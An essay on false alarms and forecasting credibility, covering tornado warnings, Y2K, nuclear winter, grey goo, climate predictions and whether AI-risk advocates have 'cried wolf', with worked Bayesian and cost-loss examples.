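In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) compared the cost of responding to the boy's shouts with the loss from a wolf attack. If six villagers run up the hill and each loses an hour of work worth $10, the response costs $60. A wolf that kills three sheep worth $200 each does $600 of damage. The ratio of cost to loss is 0.1, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, and up to 90% of his shouts may be false alarms. The villagers stopped responding when about two in three had been false.

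Roulston and Smith then asked what a forecaster should do if listeners behave like those villagers. Let q be the share of warnings that people act on. When the forecaster warns, the expected cost is

qC + (1 − q)pL

The first term is the cost of protection for people who act, and the second is the expected loss for those who don't. A forecaster who warns at a lower probability raises more false alarms, so q falls. Roulston and Smith represented this by

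q = t^λ

where t is the lowest probability at which the forecaster warns and λ measures how little patience listeners have with false alarms. If λ is 0, everyone always responds. If it is 0.2, about 40% respond when the threshold is 1%, and about 79% when it is 30%.

For a danger with a C/L of 0.01, meaning that protection costs 1% of the loss it would prevent, they found that the best probability threshold for issuing a warning could rise from 1% to about 30%, which cut the average cost by more than half. The forecaster doesn't warn about dangers with a 20% probability, so that more people respond to warnings about those with a 40% probability. They noted that Britain's Met Office used a threshold of 60% for early warnings of severe weather, far higher than the ordinary rule would suggest.

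The benefit falls to less than 5% when listeners are very impatient and confident forecasts are rare. Both conditions probably apply to warnings of an unprecedented catastrophe. Someone who waits to be 60% sure of such a catastrophe may never give a warning. Roulston and Smith also assumed that the cry-wolf effect exists and worked out what would follow, without measuring the effect itself.

They preferred forecasters to publish the probability itself. Each listener can then compare it with their own costs, and a family beside the river can act on a smaller chance of a flood than a family on the hill.

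Two laboratory experiments support this advice. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) had students play 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay to avoid the risk of losing 100 tokens. Protection cost 25 or 75 tokens, depending on the group. Before each round, some students saw the probability of a loss, some saw a flat recommendation, and others saw both or neither. Recommendations were better at getting people to do what they would have done without a forecast, but probabilities were better at getting them to do something else, which is usually the purpose of a warning. The cry-wolf effect was stronger for recommendations, which Bolton and Katok attributed to their false certainty. Giving both captured most of the advantages of each. However, the average chance of a loss was 50%, far higher than the chance of a rare disaster.

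In the other experiment, reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants used a forecast and a computer's advice to decide whether to salt a town's roads before a cold night. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change how often people followed the advice, but adding a probability to the forecast led them to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

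### Tornado warnings and a dam siren

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, which makes tornadoes a good test of the cry-wolf effect outside the laboratory. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared areas with different false-alarm rates, using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and adjusting for other differences. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more.

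This is a large effect on an important outcome, but Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe how people responded to the sirens. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, came closer to doing so by interviewing about 800 people within a month of a tornado warning in their county. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. In the researchers' statistical model, a ten-percentage-point increase in the false alarm rate lowered the odds of acting by about 18%.

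The same interviews make this hard to explain with the fable. On a scale from 1 to 10, 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings in most of these areas were false. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, a county's actual rate did not predict people's answers. If people hadn't noticed the false alarms, they can't have consciously lost faith because of them. Perhaps they responded to a pattern they couldn't report, or the counties differed in some other way. Trainor and colleagues urged "significant caution" about their result, and noted that most earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had found no cry-wolf effect.

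Later studies have also found weak effects or none. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. Neither a county's actual false alarm rate nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who *thought* false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. But the average participant lived in a county where about 87% of warnings were false, so the survey included few people from places with reliable warnings for comparison. In Japan, *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* reports a survey of 419 people after a tropical storm in 2023. Those who had expected many false alarms were about as likely to protect themselves as similar people who had not.

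Trust may fall even where behaviour doesn't change. Ripberger and colleagues, whose work Lim and colleagues summarise, found that false alarms and tornadoes that arrived without a warning both lowered trust in the National Weather Service. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes an online experiment with a similar result. People spent less on protection when forecasts often raised false alarms than when forecasts were accurate. If forecasts often missed dangerous seasons, people spent more whatever the forecast, because they stopped believing predictions of a safe season. People who wrongly dismiss a danger can therefore lose credibility too.

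American forecasters have nevertheless raised their threshold for tornado warnings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes the result and quotes Simmons in favour of fewer false alarms.

The most worrying case is in Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people below a dam in Washington State. One morning in July 2020, a loudspeaker announced that the dam had failed and told everyone to leave. Families fled, and a traffic jam trapped some of them in the path of the expected flood. A crew working on the warning system had set off the alarm by mistake. Seven more false alarms followed within four years. The mayor told Nautilus that he drives to the evacuation site each time and finds nobody else there. But the head of a local centre for older people said the first alarm had made her organisation better prepared.

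These sirens went off because of malfunctions, so residents had good reason to stop trusting them. But a forecaster who gives a 2% chance of a flood has made no mistake if the flood doesn't come. Many people seem to recognise the difference. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable prediction that didn't come true, while 35% described a warning that nobody should have given.

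### Seventy-nine dates for a climate apocalypse

A warning about the end of civilisation may take decades to be proved wrong. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe, beginning with the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed without the predicted catastrophe. According to a summary from their university, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), the 11 predictions from before 2000 were for an average of 22 years ahead, and the 68 later ones were for an average of 21.

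That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the 11 earlier predictions are too few for a precise average and the horizons of the later ones varied widely. At least 37 of the 68 later predictions had expired by 2020, so their horizons were about 20 years or less, and others must have been much longer. Still, 48 of the 79 predictions had proved wrong by 2020.

Rode and Fischbeck were more troubled by how certain the forecasters sounded. About 43% of the predictions were made without any stated uncertainty about the date. The biologist Paul Ehrlich gave some of his predictions "near certainty", and Prince Charles repeatedly set a deadline for preventing "irretrievable ecosystem collapse", then set a new one when it passed. Because these were deadlines for action, the collapse could still come later, but someone who keeps replacing a final deadline gives listeners good reason to doubt the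 next one.

Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their predictions, and non-scientists in less than half of theirs. Predictions that mentioned uncertainty had fewer search results online. Rode and Fischbeck suggested that the media may be biased against uncertainty rather than against science. Fame could also explain part of the pattern, since famous people get more coverage than climatologists whether or not they mention uncertainty.

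Rode and Fischbeck also argued that these failures can unfairly discredit the science. A researcher may correctly predict that the sea will rise by half a metre, and a campaigner may add that the rise will drown a city. If the city builds a wall and survives, people may doubt the researcher's prediction as well. This is plausible, but Rode and Fischbeck counted predictions and did not measure whether trust had fallen. The tornado studies suggest that trust need not fall by much.

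### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

At the *New York Times* DealBook Summit in December 2024, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo dismissed fears of AI catastrophe by comparing them to earlier fears about technology. She said that everything from trains to electricity was once "considered the end of the world". At the same event, the journalist Kevin Roose spoke about the predictions of AI safety advocates in particular. He said they had "a crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing systems that didn't end the world.

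Guo's examples are exaggerated. Victorian doctors speculated that the speed and jolting of trains could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers wanted safer electric wires after several people had died, but neither group expected human extinction. A closer precedent is the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. A man in Hawaii sued to stop the collider in 2008 for that reason. Physicists had studied the idea and rejected it, but some of the most respected AI researchers fear that AI could cause human extinction. They may all be wrong, but fears that experts rejected provide a poor base rate for a fear that many experts hold.

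The doctors who worried about railway madness are a better example for the critics, because people at the time treated them as experts. But a list of fears that came to nothing can't provide a historical base rate, because it leaves out the fears that came true. In the 1920s, for example, some public health specialists correctly warned that lead in petrol would poison the public.

To show that someone's prediction failed, a critic has to identify who made it, what event they predicted and by what date. The best-known warnings about AI don't provide all three. The open letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month pause, and in May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority, but neither gave a date for a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that AI more intelligent than people might arrive in 5 to 20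 years. That range extends to 2043, and it is for the arrival of the technology, not for a disaster.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's early forecast that AI would very probably arrive by 2025, which he later disowned, comes closer to a failed prediction. But it was also about when AI would arrive, not about catastrophe, and whether it failed depends on what he meant by AI. Someone less prominent has probably predicted a catastrophe by a date that has now passed, but critics who accuse a whole movement of failed predictions should be able to quote more than one isolated example. People have scored some specific forecasts about AI, just as they could check Carl Sagan's failed forecast about burning oil wells in Kuwait.

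Critics often treat a call for precaution as if it were a prediction. In 2023 The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, proposed strict rules for general-purpose models trained with at least 10^23 calculations. Developers would have had to submit to outside audits and withdraw any model they couldn't show to be trustworthy. Meta had already released Llama 2, which was above that threshold, and no catastrophe followed. The threshold now looks too low, but the proposal was a precaution and did not imply that every model it covered, including Llama 2, would be catastrophic.

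A call for precaution implies a minimum probability of harm. By the cost-loss rule, someone who demands a measure that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent is implying that the danger is at least 10% likely. If they demand it for 30 successive AI models and nothing happens, they have probably overestimated the danger, because 30 independent 10% risks would all pass without harm only about 4% of the time (0.9^30). If the measure costs only a hundredth of the loss, the implied minimum risk is 1%, and 30 harmless releases would be unsurprising, with a probability of about 74%. Advocates of cheap precautions can therefore raise many more false alarms than advocates of expensive ones before their record suggests that they overestimated the danger.

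### The caution over GPT-2

Critics' most common example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly convincing text. OpenAI published only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full one to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. News outlets ran headlines saying that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release. The company published larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. People now use much more capable models every day, so OpenAI's caution looks old-fashioned.

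OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 for nine months to study a moderate harm, and had not claimed that the model might kill anyone. If it put the chance of serious misuse at, say, 5%, it should have expected none. The absence of serious misuse is better evidence against a high estimate of the danger, though still imperfect, because the delay gave other people time to prepare.

Critics have a stronger case against the publicity, because withholding a product for being too powerful also advertises its power. Many people remember the phrase "too dangerous to release" but not that the warning was about spam and fake news. A modest warning can later harm the speaker's credibility if people remember it as an extreme one.

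### Can a warning without a date fail?

People who fear AI often respond to accusations of crying wolf by saying that they never gave a date for catastrophe, so no predicted date has passed. Yudkowsky now generally declines to give one. This reply is true of undated warnings, but years without a catastrophe can still be evidence against such a warning if it implied some risk in those years.

Suppose that a listener gives even odds to two claims: that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in each decade, and that it poses no risk at all. If the 10% is spread evenly over the decade, the chance of three quiet years is 0.9^0.3, or 96.9%. If there is no risk, the chance is 100%. After three quiet years, the listener's belief in the first claim should be

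0.969 / (0.969 + 1) ≈ 0.49

It has fallen from 50% to about 49%. The table repeats the calculation for stronger claims, each starting from even odds against no risk.

| Claim | Chance of three quiet years | Belief after three quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% per decade | 97% | 49% |
| 50% per decade | 81% | 45% |
| 90% within three years | 10% | 9% |
| Certain within three years | 0% | 0% |

Three years without a catastrophe refute any prediction that gave it a 100% chance of happening in that time, and nearly refute those that gave it 90%. They barely affect an estimate like Evan Hubinger's, which is roughly the claim in the first row. Even after 30 years without a catastrophe, belief in a 10% risk per decade would have fallen only to 42%. Roose's observation that systems "keep not ending the world" is therefore a strong argument only against the most confident predictions.

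The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year. If the danger lies only in systems that nobody has built yet, as Hubinger and Jacob Coxon believe, a run of years without a catastrophe is equally likely whether the two are right or wrong, and belief should stay at 50%.

Critics have a fair complaint about warnings that no year without a catastrophe can count against. Such years can't support the warning either, so listeners should not give the speaker credit for avoiding a failed prediction. A speaker who wants a track record has to predict what should happen before the catastrophe, such as what AI systems will be able to do by a certain year or how they will behave in tests. Without such predictions, listeners can judge only the speaker's argument.

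### The year-2000 bug

A warning that didn't come true is harder to judge if people acted on it. In the prevention paradox, a warning leads people to prevent a harm, and the warning then looks like a false alarm because the harm never came.

The usual example is the year-2000 bug, or Y2K. To save memory, many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year. In 1999 such a program could work out the age of someone born in 1965 by subtracting 65 from 99, which gives 34. In 2000 it would subtract 65 from 00 and get −65. Programmers feared that errors like this would stop payments and shut down machinery, and some popular accounts predicted that planes would fall out of the sky. Governments and companies around the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars on checks and repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

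Within a week, people were arguing about why the Y2K bug had caused so few breakdowns. On 6 January, the New Zealand columnist Keith Rankin noted that some already called the bug a conspiracy by computer consultants. He argued in *Rankin On Thursday* (2000) that the benefits of the repairs had exceeded their costs. Others who defend the spending say the lack of breakdowns shows that it worked. *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, in The Canberra Times, presents both this view and the opposite one. It also reports that Australia's Treasury had thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence.

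John Quiggin, an economist at the University of Queensland, is the best-known critic of Y2K spending. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he judged most of it "unproductive or, at least, misdirected". His main argument is that countries that did almost nothing were also unaffected, a point he made briefly in a blog post, *Mini Y2K on the way* (2005).

Countries that didn't repair their computers provide the right type of evidence about whether the Y2K bug was serious, because a quiet new year in a country that did is almost no evidence either way. Suppose, with invented figures, that if the bug was serious, 90% of countries that made repairs would have had a quiet new year, but only 20% of those that didn't. If the bug was minor, 95% of both groups would have had one. A quiet new year in a country that made repairs then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95, and hardly changes the odds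 that the bug was serious. In a country that made none, the ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21, which cuts those odds to about a fifth.

The 20% may be too low, though. Countries that made few repairs may also have depended less on computers, and some of their software came from companies that had already repaired it for customers elsewhere. Quiggin's comparison therefore weakens the claim that the repairs averted a worldwide disaster, but it doesn't show that the repairs were useless in the countries that made most of them.

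Small businesses are a closer comparison. In *Y2K*, written 25 years later, Quiggin recalls an American report that called the repairs a success but concluded that small businesses had been right to wait and fix whatever failed. By the cost-loss rule, both conclusions can be correct. If a shop's accounts program breaks, the owner can repair it the next day, so L is small and checking every machine in advance is a waste. If a bank can't process payments, or a missile warning system misreads the date, L is so large that even a small chance of failure justifies a careful check. The United States and Russia worked together to make sure neither would mistake a computer fault for a nuclear attack, which was sensible whether or not a fault would have occurred.

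The argument over the Y2K repairs has lasted so long partly because few people collected the evidence that could settle it. Before repairing a computer, an engineer could set its clock forward to 1 January 2000 and see what broke. If governments had published how many systems failed such tests, and how badly, people could estimate how much harm the repairs prevented. Quiggin found almost no peer-reviewed research on how serious the problem was, and he dismissed the reports of failed tests as anecdotes.

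## Evidence that separates an accurate warning from an overstated one

Engineers could test a computer for the year-2000 bug by setting its clock forward. No similar test can show whether AI will destroy the world, but people can check parts of a warning or a reassurance before the predicted disaster would happen.

### Six tests

This list runs from the strongest test to the weakest, with the dam inspector as the example.

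1. A mechanism whose steps others can check. An inspector who says that water is carrying soil away from under the north end of the wall has told critics where to dig. Someone who says the dam is safe should be able to explain what will hold it up.
2. Predictions of intermediate events, recorded in advance. If the inspector is right, the stream below the dam should turn muddy before the wall moves. A sceptic can predict in writing that it will run clear.
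3. Independent replication. A second engineer takes new measurements and gets the same result. Ten engineers who have only read the inspector's report add very little.
4. Calibration on past forecasts. The inspector's past percentages should match how often the dams failed, and so should those of someone who usually says 0.1%.
5. Revision when the evidence changes. If the stream runs clear for years, the inspector should lower the estimate, and if it turns muddy, the sceptic should raise theirs.
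6. Costs and benefits to the speaker. An inspector who sells repairs gains from a warning, and the owner of the dam gains from a reassurance.

Mechanism, prediction and replication test the claim itself, and a listener who has examined that evidence has less need to consider the calibration, revisions and motives of the person making the claim. The strongest tests are also the hardest to apply, because examining the evidence takes skill and time. Anyone can ask who pays the person giving the warning, which may be why people spend so long on motives in public arguments about AI.

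### Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras

In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy looked for the marks of a good warning by studying experts who foresaw a disaster but were ignored. They called these experts Cassandras, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Clarke's summary in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* includes Ivor van Heerden, who modelled storm surges around New Orleans and concluded before Katrina that the levees could not withstand a hurricane of that strength. His warning did well on the test of mechanism because other engineers could check the height of the water against the height and strength of the levees.

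Clarke and Eddy used their cases to develop a "Cassandra Coefficient". The Washington Times (2017) quotes its four components: the warning, the decision-makers who must react, the person giving the warning, and the critics who reject it. An IBM blog post lists 24 factors, which readers score as high, medium, low or absent. In a talk reported in MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke stressed three of a Cassandra's traits: being a recognised expert in the field, working from data, and inviting other experts to "prove me wrong".

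Inviting other experts to challenge a warning is a weaker test than replication, though similar, because critics may fail to refute a claim merely because it is vague. Some other factors don't measure accuracy. Decision-makers often dismiss a danger because it has never happened before, and the coefficient counts this in the warning's favour. This reaction helps explain why people ignored van Heerden, but people also dismiss imaginary dangers for the same reason, so it does little to show which dangers are real.

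A larger problem is that most of the book's past cases are warnings that came true. If 90% of Cassandras work from data and 90% of mistaken experts do too, the likelihood ratio is 1, and working from data doesn't help distinguish the two groups. Clarke and Eddy would have needed a similar collection of mistaken warnings to tell whether this was the case. Ralph Gonzalez, a Gazette reader, made a related point when he commented that he could start a blog for every major city in the world, predict an economic collapse in each, and be right about a few of them without knowing anything.

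A reviewer at the blog Bayesian Investor applied Clarke and Eddy's coefficient to Bernard Madoff's fraud, one of the cases in their book. He scored the person giving the warning as high, the decision-makers as moderate, and both the warning and the critics as low, and concluded that he would have given the warnings fairly low priority. Other warnings came out as a firm "maybe". These are one reader's scores, and he expected Clarke and Eddy to disagree with some of them, but a method that leaves so much to the user can't settle many arguments. He also examined why one warning about tsunamis in Japan led to better protection for a nuclear site while many others failed. The only difference he could find in the book was that the successful expert seemed more confident, or perhaps louder.

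Clarke told the MIT audience that the sea could rise by 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075. He contrasted this with a "consensus" of 3 metres by 2100, which is itself far above the IPCC's main projections. A rise of 6 metres between 2017 and 2075 would require an average of about 103 millimetres a year, roughly thirty times the rate that satellites have measured. An ice sheet could still collapse quickly, but the rate would have to increase enormously within the next few decades, and anyone could observe that increase. Clarke's article includes a similar forecast from James Hansen, whom the book counts as a Cassandra because he was right about warming in 1988. That record is a reason to listen to Hansen's sea-level forecast, but it is not evidence about how fast ice breaks up.

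### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Unlike Clarke and Eddy, who collected warnings that people had wrongly ignored, Hansen and Tickner looked for warnings that governments had wrongly acted on. Their study, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, is a chapter in a 2013 report by the European Environment Agency. For an earlier volume, the agency had asked industry for examples of such warnings and received none it considered suitable. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* mentions the year-2000 bug as a candidate for later study.

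Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most of them in a handful of works. They counted an alarm as a "regulatory false positive" only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

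Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 cases that had been called false positives and confirmed only four: the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and extra planting of maize in 1971 in case a crop disease returned. In about a third of the 88 cases the risk was real, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. They concluded that the fear of false positives is misplaced.

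Four out of 88 is about 5%, but this isn't the share of all warnings that are false, because the list began with cases that critics of regulation chose. It leaves out the warnings that everyone accepts were right and the mistaken ones that nobody wrote about. The result does show that critics' lists of false alarms need checking.

The definition also excludes false alarms that no government acted on, as a critic on the Cambridge Network website pointed out. One example is the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Large studies found no link, but the claim frightened parents and vaccination rates in Britain fell. Hansen and Tickner classed it as an "unregulated alarm" because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Anyone studying how warnings mislead people would want to count this claim.

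Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the review for calling risks "real" on weak grounds. In some cases Hansen and his colleagues had treated a regulator's deliberately cautious upper estimate as the true value, or a disputed statistical association as a proven cause. Cox argued that such criteria could make even a non-existent risk look real. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but are confident that genuine false positives are rare.

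Classifying warnings only as true or false also hides exaggeration. Hansen and Tickner class acid rain as a real risk because it damaged sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States. The American assessment that reported this damage also found no known harm to most forests. Someone who warned in the 1980s that acid rain would kill forests everywhere was describing a real danger but overstating its extent.

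The swine flu campaign was the opposite combination, a false alarm that may not have been an overstatement. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the 1918 flu, and one died. Officials feared a pandemic partly because of theories that epidemics came in cycles. According to one theory, major epidemics came every eleven years, as in 1946, 1957 and 1968, and the next was due in 1977. Three dates are weak evidence of a cycle, and eleven years after 1968 is 1979, not 1977. The theory also included no mechanism that anyone could check.

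But the officials didn't need to be sure. The vaccine programme's budget was $135 million, and the 1968 pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. By the cost-loss rule, vaccination was worthwhile if the chance of a similar pandemic was above about 3.5%, assuming that the vaccine worked and did no harm. The campaign caused some deaths, and no pandemic came. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Some officials thought that distributing it would then take too long, and the committee never properly discussed the idea.

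### Nuclear winter

In October 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan told readers of *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine, that a nuclear war could plunge the world into months of cold and darkness. Two months later, he and four colleagues published the underlying scientific paper in *Science*. They argued that burning cities would send up huge amounts of soot, which would block sunlight, and that after a war of several thousand megatons land temperatures could fall to between −15°C and −25°C.

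The theory of nuclear winter did well when judged by its mechanism, because scientists could study most of the steps without a war. The steps were how much would burn, how much soot the fires would make, how high the soot would rise, how long it would stay there, and how much the ground would cool. Someone who judged the warning by its style would have distrusted it, since it appeared in a Sunday magazine before it appeared in a journal.

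The 1983 nuclear winter model overstated the cooling because it treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the oceans, which store heat and keep nearby land from cooling so fast. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published results from a three-dimensional model that showed much milder cooling. They judged the original "global apocalyptic conclusions" extremely improbable, but still thought the effects on farming could be serious. Schneider, who later described the "double ethical bind", helped correct the overstatement even though he too was worried about environmental dangers.

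In January 1991, as Iraq threatened to burn Kuwait's oil wells, Carl Sagan warned that the smoke could rise into the upper atmosphere and disrupt farming across much of Asia. In a televised debate with Sagan, the physicist Fred Singer predicted that the smoke would stay low and wash out within days. Iraqi troops set more than 600 wells on fire. The sky over parts of the Gulf went dark at noon and temperatures there fell by several degrees, but little smoke reached the stratosphere and it did not disrupt Asia's harvests. Singer's forecast was closer, although the smoke rose higher than he had expected. Sagan later listed the episode among his own mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World*.

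Smoke from Kuwait's oil fires did not reach the stratosphere. This refuted Sagan's forecast about Kuwait and was evidence that he had been too confident about how easily smoke rises, but it didn't test how cities burn. Oil wells burn steadily for months, while a city in a firestorm may burn within hours and drive its smoke much higher. Suppose, with invented figures, that the oil smoke had a 60% chance of reaching the stratosphere if the theory of nuclear winter was right, and a 10% chance if it was wrong. The likelihood ratio for the smoke staying below the stratosphere is then 0.40 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.44. That result should have cut the odds on the theory by more than half, but it didn't refute the theory.

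Later evidence is mixed. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model and found that 150 million tonnes of soot would cool the world by 7 to 8°C on average, with effects lasting more than a decade. In 2017 smoke from wildfires in British Columbia rose from about 12 to 23 kilometres over two months as sunlight warmed it, so scientists have now observed the process that did not occur over Kuwait. But in 2018 a team at Los Alamos modelled the fires from a hypothetical war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cause a lasting winter. Robock's group replied that the team had assumed too little fuel.

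A 2025 report from the US National Academies, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, traces the effects of the weapons on climate, food and society. It finds large uncertainties, including how much material would burn and how much soot would result. Over four decades, the disagreement has narrowed from whether a nuclear winter is physically possible to quantities that researchers can try to measure. People overstate what scientists know if they still quote the temperatures predicted in 1983 or say that the Kuwait oil fires proved the theory false.

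### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. If one such machine copied itself every thousand seconds, and each copy did the same, there would be about 68 billion after ten hours (2^36). In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, though Drexler added the condition "if the bottle of chemicals hadn't run dry long before". He feared that a version able to feed on living things could escape and turn the biosphere to dust, which became known as the "grey goo" problem.

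Drexler's doubling calculation is correct, but it doesn't show that anyone can build a self-replicating machine. A free-living replicator has to find raw materials and energy, get rid of heat, and copy itself accurately outdoors, and each of these needed its own evidence. Drexler gave no date and no intermediate prediction that could have failed, so the absence of such a machine since 1986 is only weak evidence against his warning.

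Eric Drexler changed his mind about grey goo because of an argument about design. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing doesn't need free-living replicators. A desk-sized factory could make products, including parts for another factory, with machines that were fixed in place and useless without a supply of special chemicals. Nobody would build a grey goo machine by accident, because it would be much harder to make and would have no commercial use. Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

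This retreat removed the accidental route to disaster, but Phoenix and Drexler still thought that somebody might build such a machine deliberately, and they worried more about new weapons and an arms race. The paper also did not show that molecular manufacturing was possible, which many chemists doubted. Drexler deserves credit for revising a famous claim in public, though he also had a reason to do so, since grey goo had made his whole field look ridiculous.

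Paul Ehrlich responded differently from Drexler when famines he had predicted failed to arrive. In 2015 he said of his 1968 book *The Population Bomb* that his language "would be even more apocalyptic today". Other things being equal, a listener should trust Drexler's next warning more than Ehrlich's.

### The forecasting records of both sides

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast short-term and long-term dangers to humanity. Some were experts in fields such as AI or nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The hope was that accuracy on those questions would show whose forecasts about extinction to trust.

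The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. This counts equally against worried experts who cite their forecasting record and sceptics who cite the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk. The evidence is still thin, because only some of the questions concerned AI and the groups in the tournament differed so little in accuracy that a weak relationship would have been hard to detect.

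Both groups underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. An AI system did so in July 2025. On three written tests of AI systems, the experts again gave a higher probability to what happened. On MMLU, for example, they gave 25% and the superforecasters gave 7.2%. But both groups were too optimistic about green technology. They expected machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air by 2024 than they did, and the experts missed by more. The experts may have been more accurate about AI partly because they expected fast progress in general.

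*AI 2027*, a dated scenario of AI progress and possible catastrophe, gave critics much more to check. In early 2026 its authors graded its predictions for 2025. They judged that measurable progress had run at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace, the progress the scenario expected in a year would take about eighteen months. The authors were grading their own work, but the predictions are public, so anyone can repeat the exercise. The grades support the view that AI is improving quickly and count against the scenario's exact dates. They are weak evidence about its catastrophic ending, because none of the predictions for 2025 depended on it.

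Sceptics' predictions can also be checked against what happened. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Dan Luu checked those of the most widely cited AI sceptic he had come across. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22% in both 2024 and 2025. Zitron also wrote that Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the chief executive should lose his job, but Gemini reached 750 million. Luu found that Zitron's predictions were generally wrong, and thought the reasoning behind them was a bigger problem than the errors. He also considered Zitron extremely overconfident, because forecasts that someone calls absurd should almost never come true.

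Luu chose the predictions informally. After seeing someone mock Zitron online, he asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking for right or wrong ones, and read the posts it linked to. He left out predictions that could hardly fail, such as one that OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money, and he expected his post to contain mistakes. Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* notes that the scored errors run up to November 2025, and that Luu found most of the later predictions either impossible to test or still open. It also calls it unfortunate that Zitron gets so much attention when better-qualified critics of AI are available, which is a good reason not to treat his record as representative of sceptics in general.

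Luu had been just as hard on optimists. In 2022 Luu scored well-known futurists from a Wikipedia list, a fairer way of choosing them, and found their predictions generally wrong. Ray Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86% accuracy, but Luu scored the same predictions at 7%. Neither the futurists' record nor Zitron's is about extinction. Zitron mostly argues that AI doesn't work well and won't make money, and a person can be wrong about both and still be right that AI won't kill everyone.

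### Why "nothing will happen" scores well

In the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that always predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or things that change slowly. A sceptic who always says "nothing will happen" would do well on such questions for the same reason.

Suppose a disaster has a true chance of 2% each year. Ann forecasts 2% every year and Bob forecasts 0%. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In a year without the disaster, Ann scores 0.02², or 0.0004, and Bob scores 0. There is a 67% chance (0.98^20) that twenty years pass without the disaster, in which case Bob has the better record even though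 Ann's probability was exactly right.

If Ann gives a disaster a 2% chance each year and Bob gives it no chance, their forecasts can be compared by squared error, where a lower score is better. In the year of the disaster, Ann scores 0.9604 and Bob scores 1. That difference of about 0.04 wipes out the lead Bob would gain in 99 quiet years. Until a disaster happens, no scoring rule can tell careful scepticism from a habit of saying no. After extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

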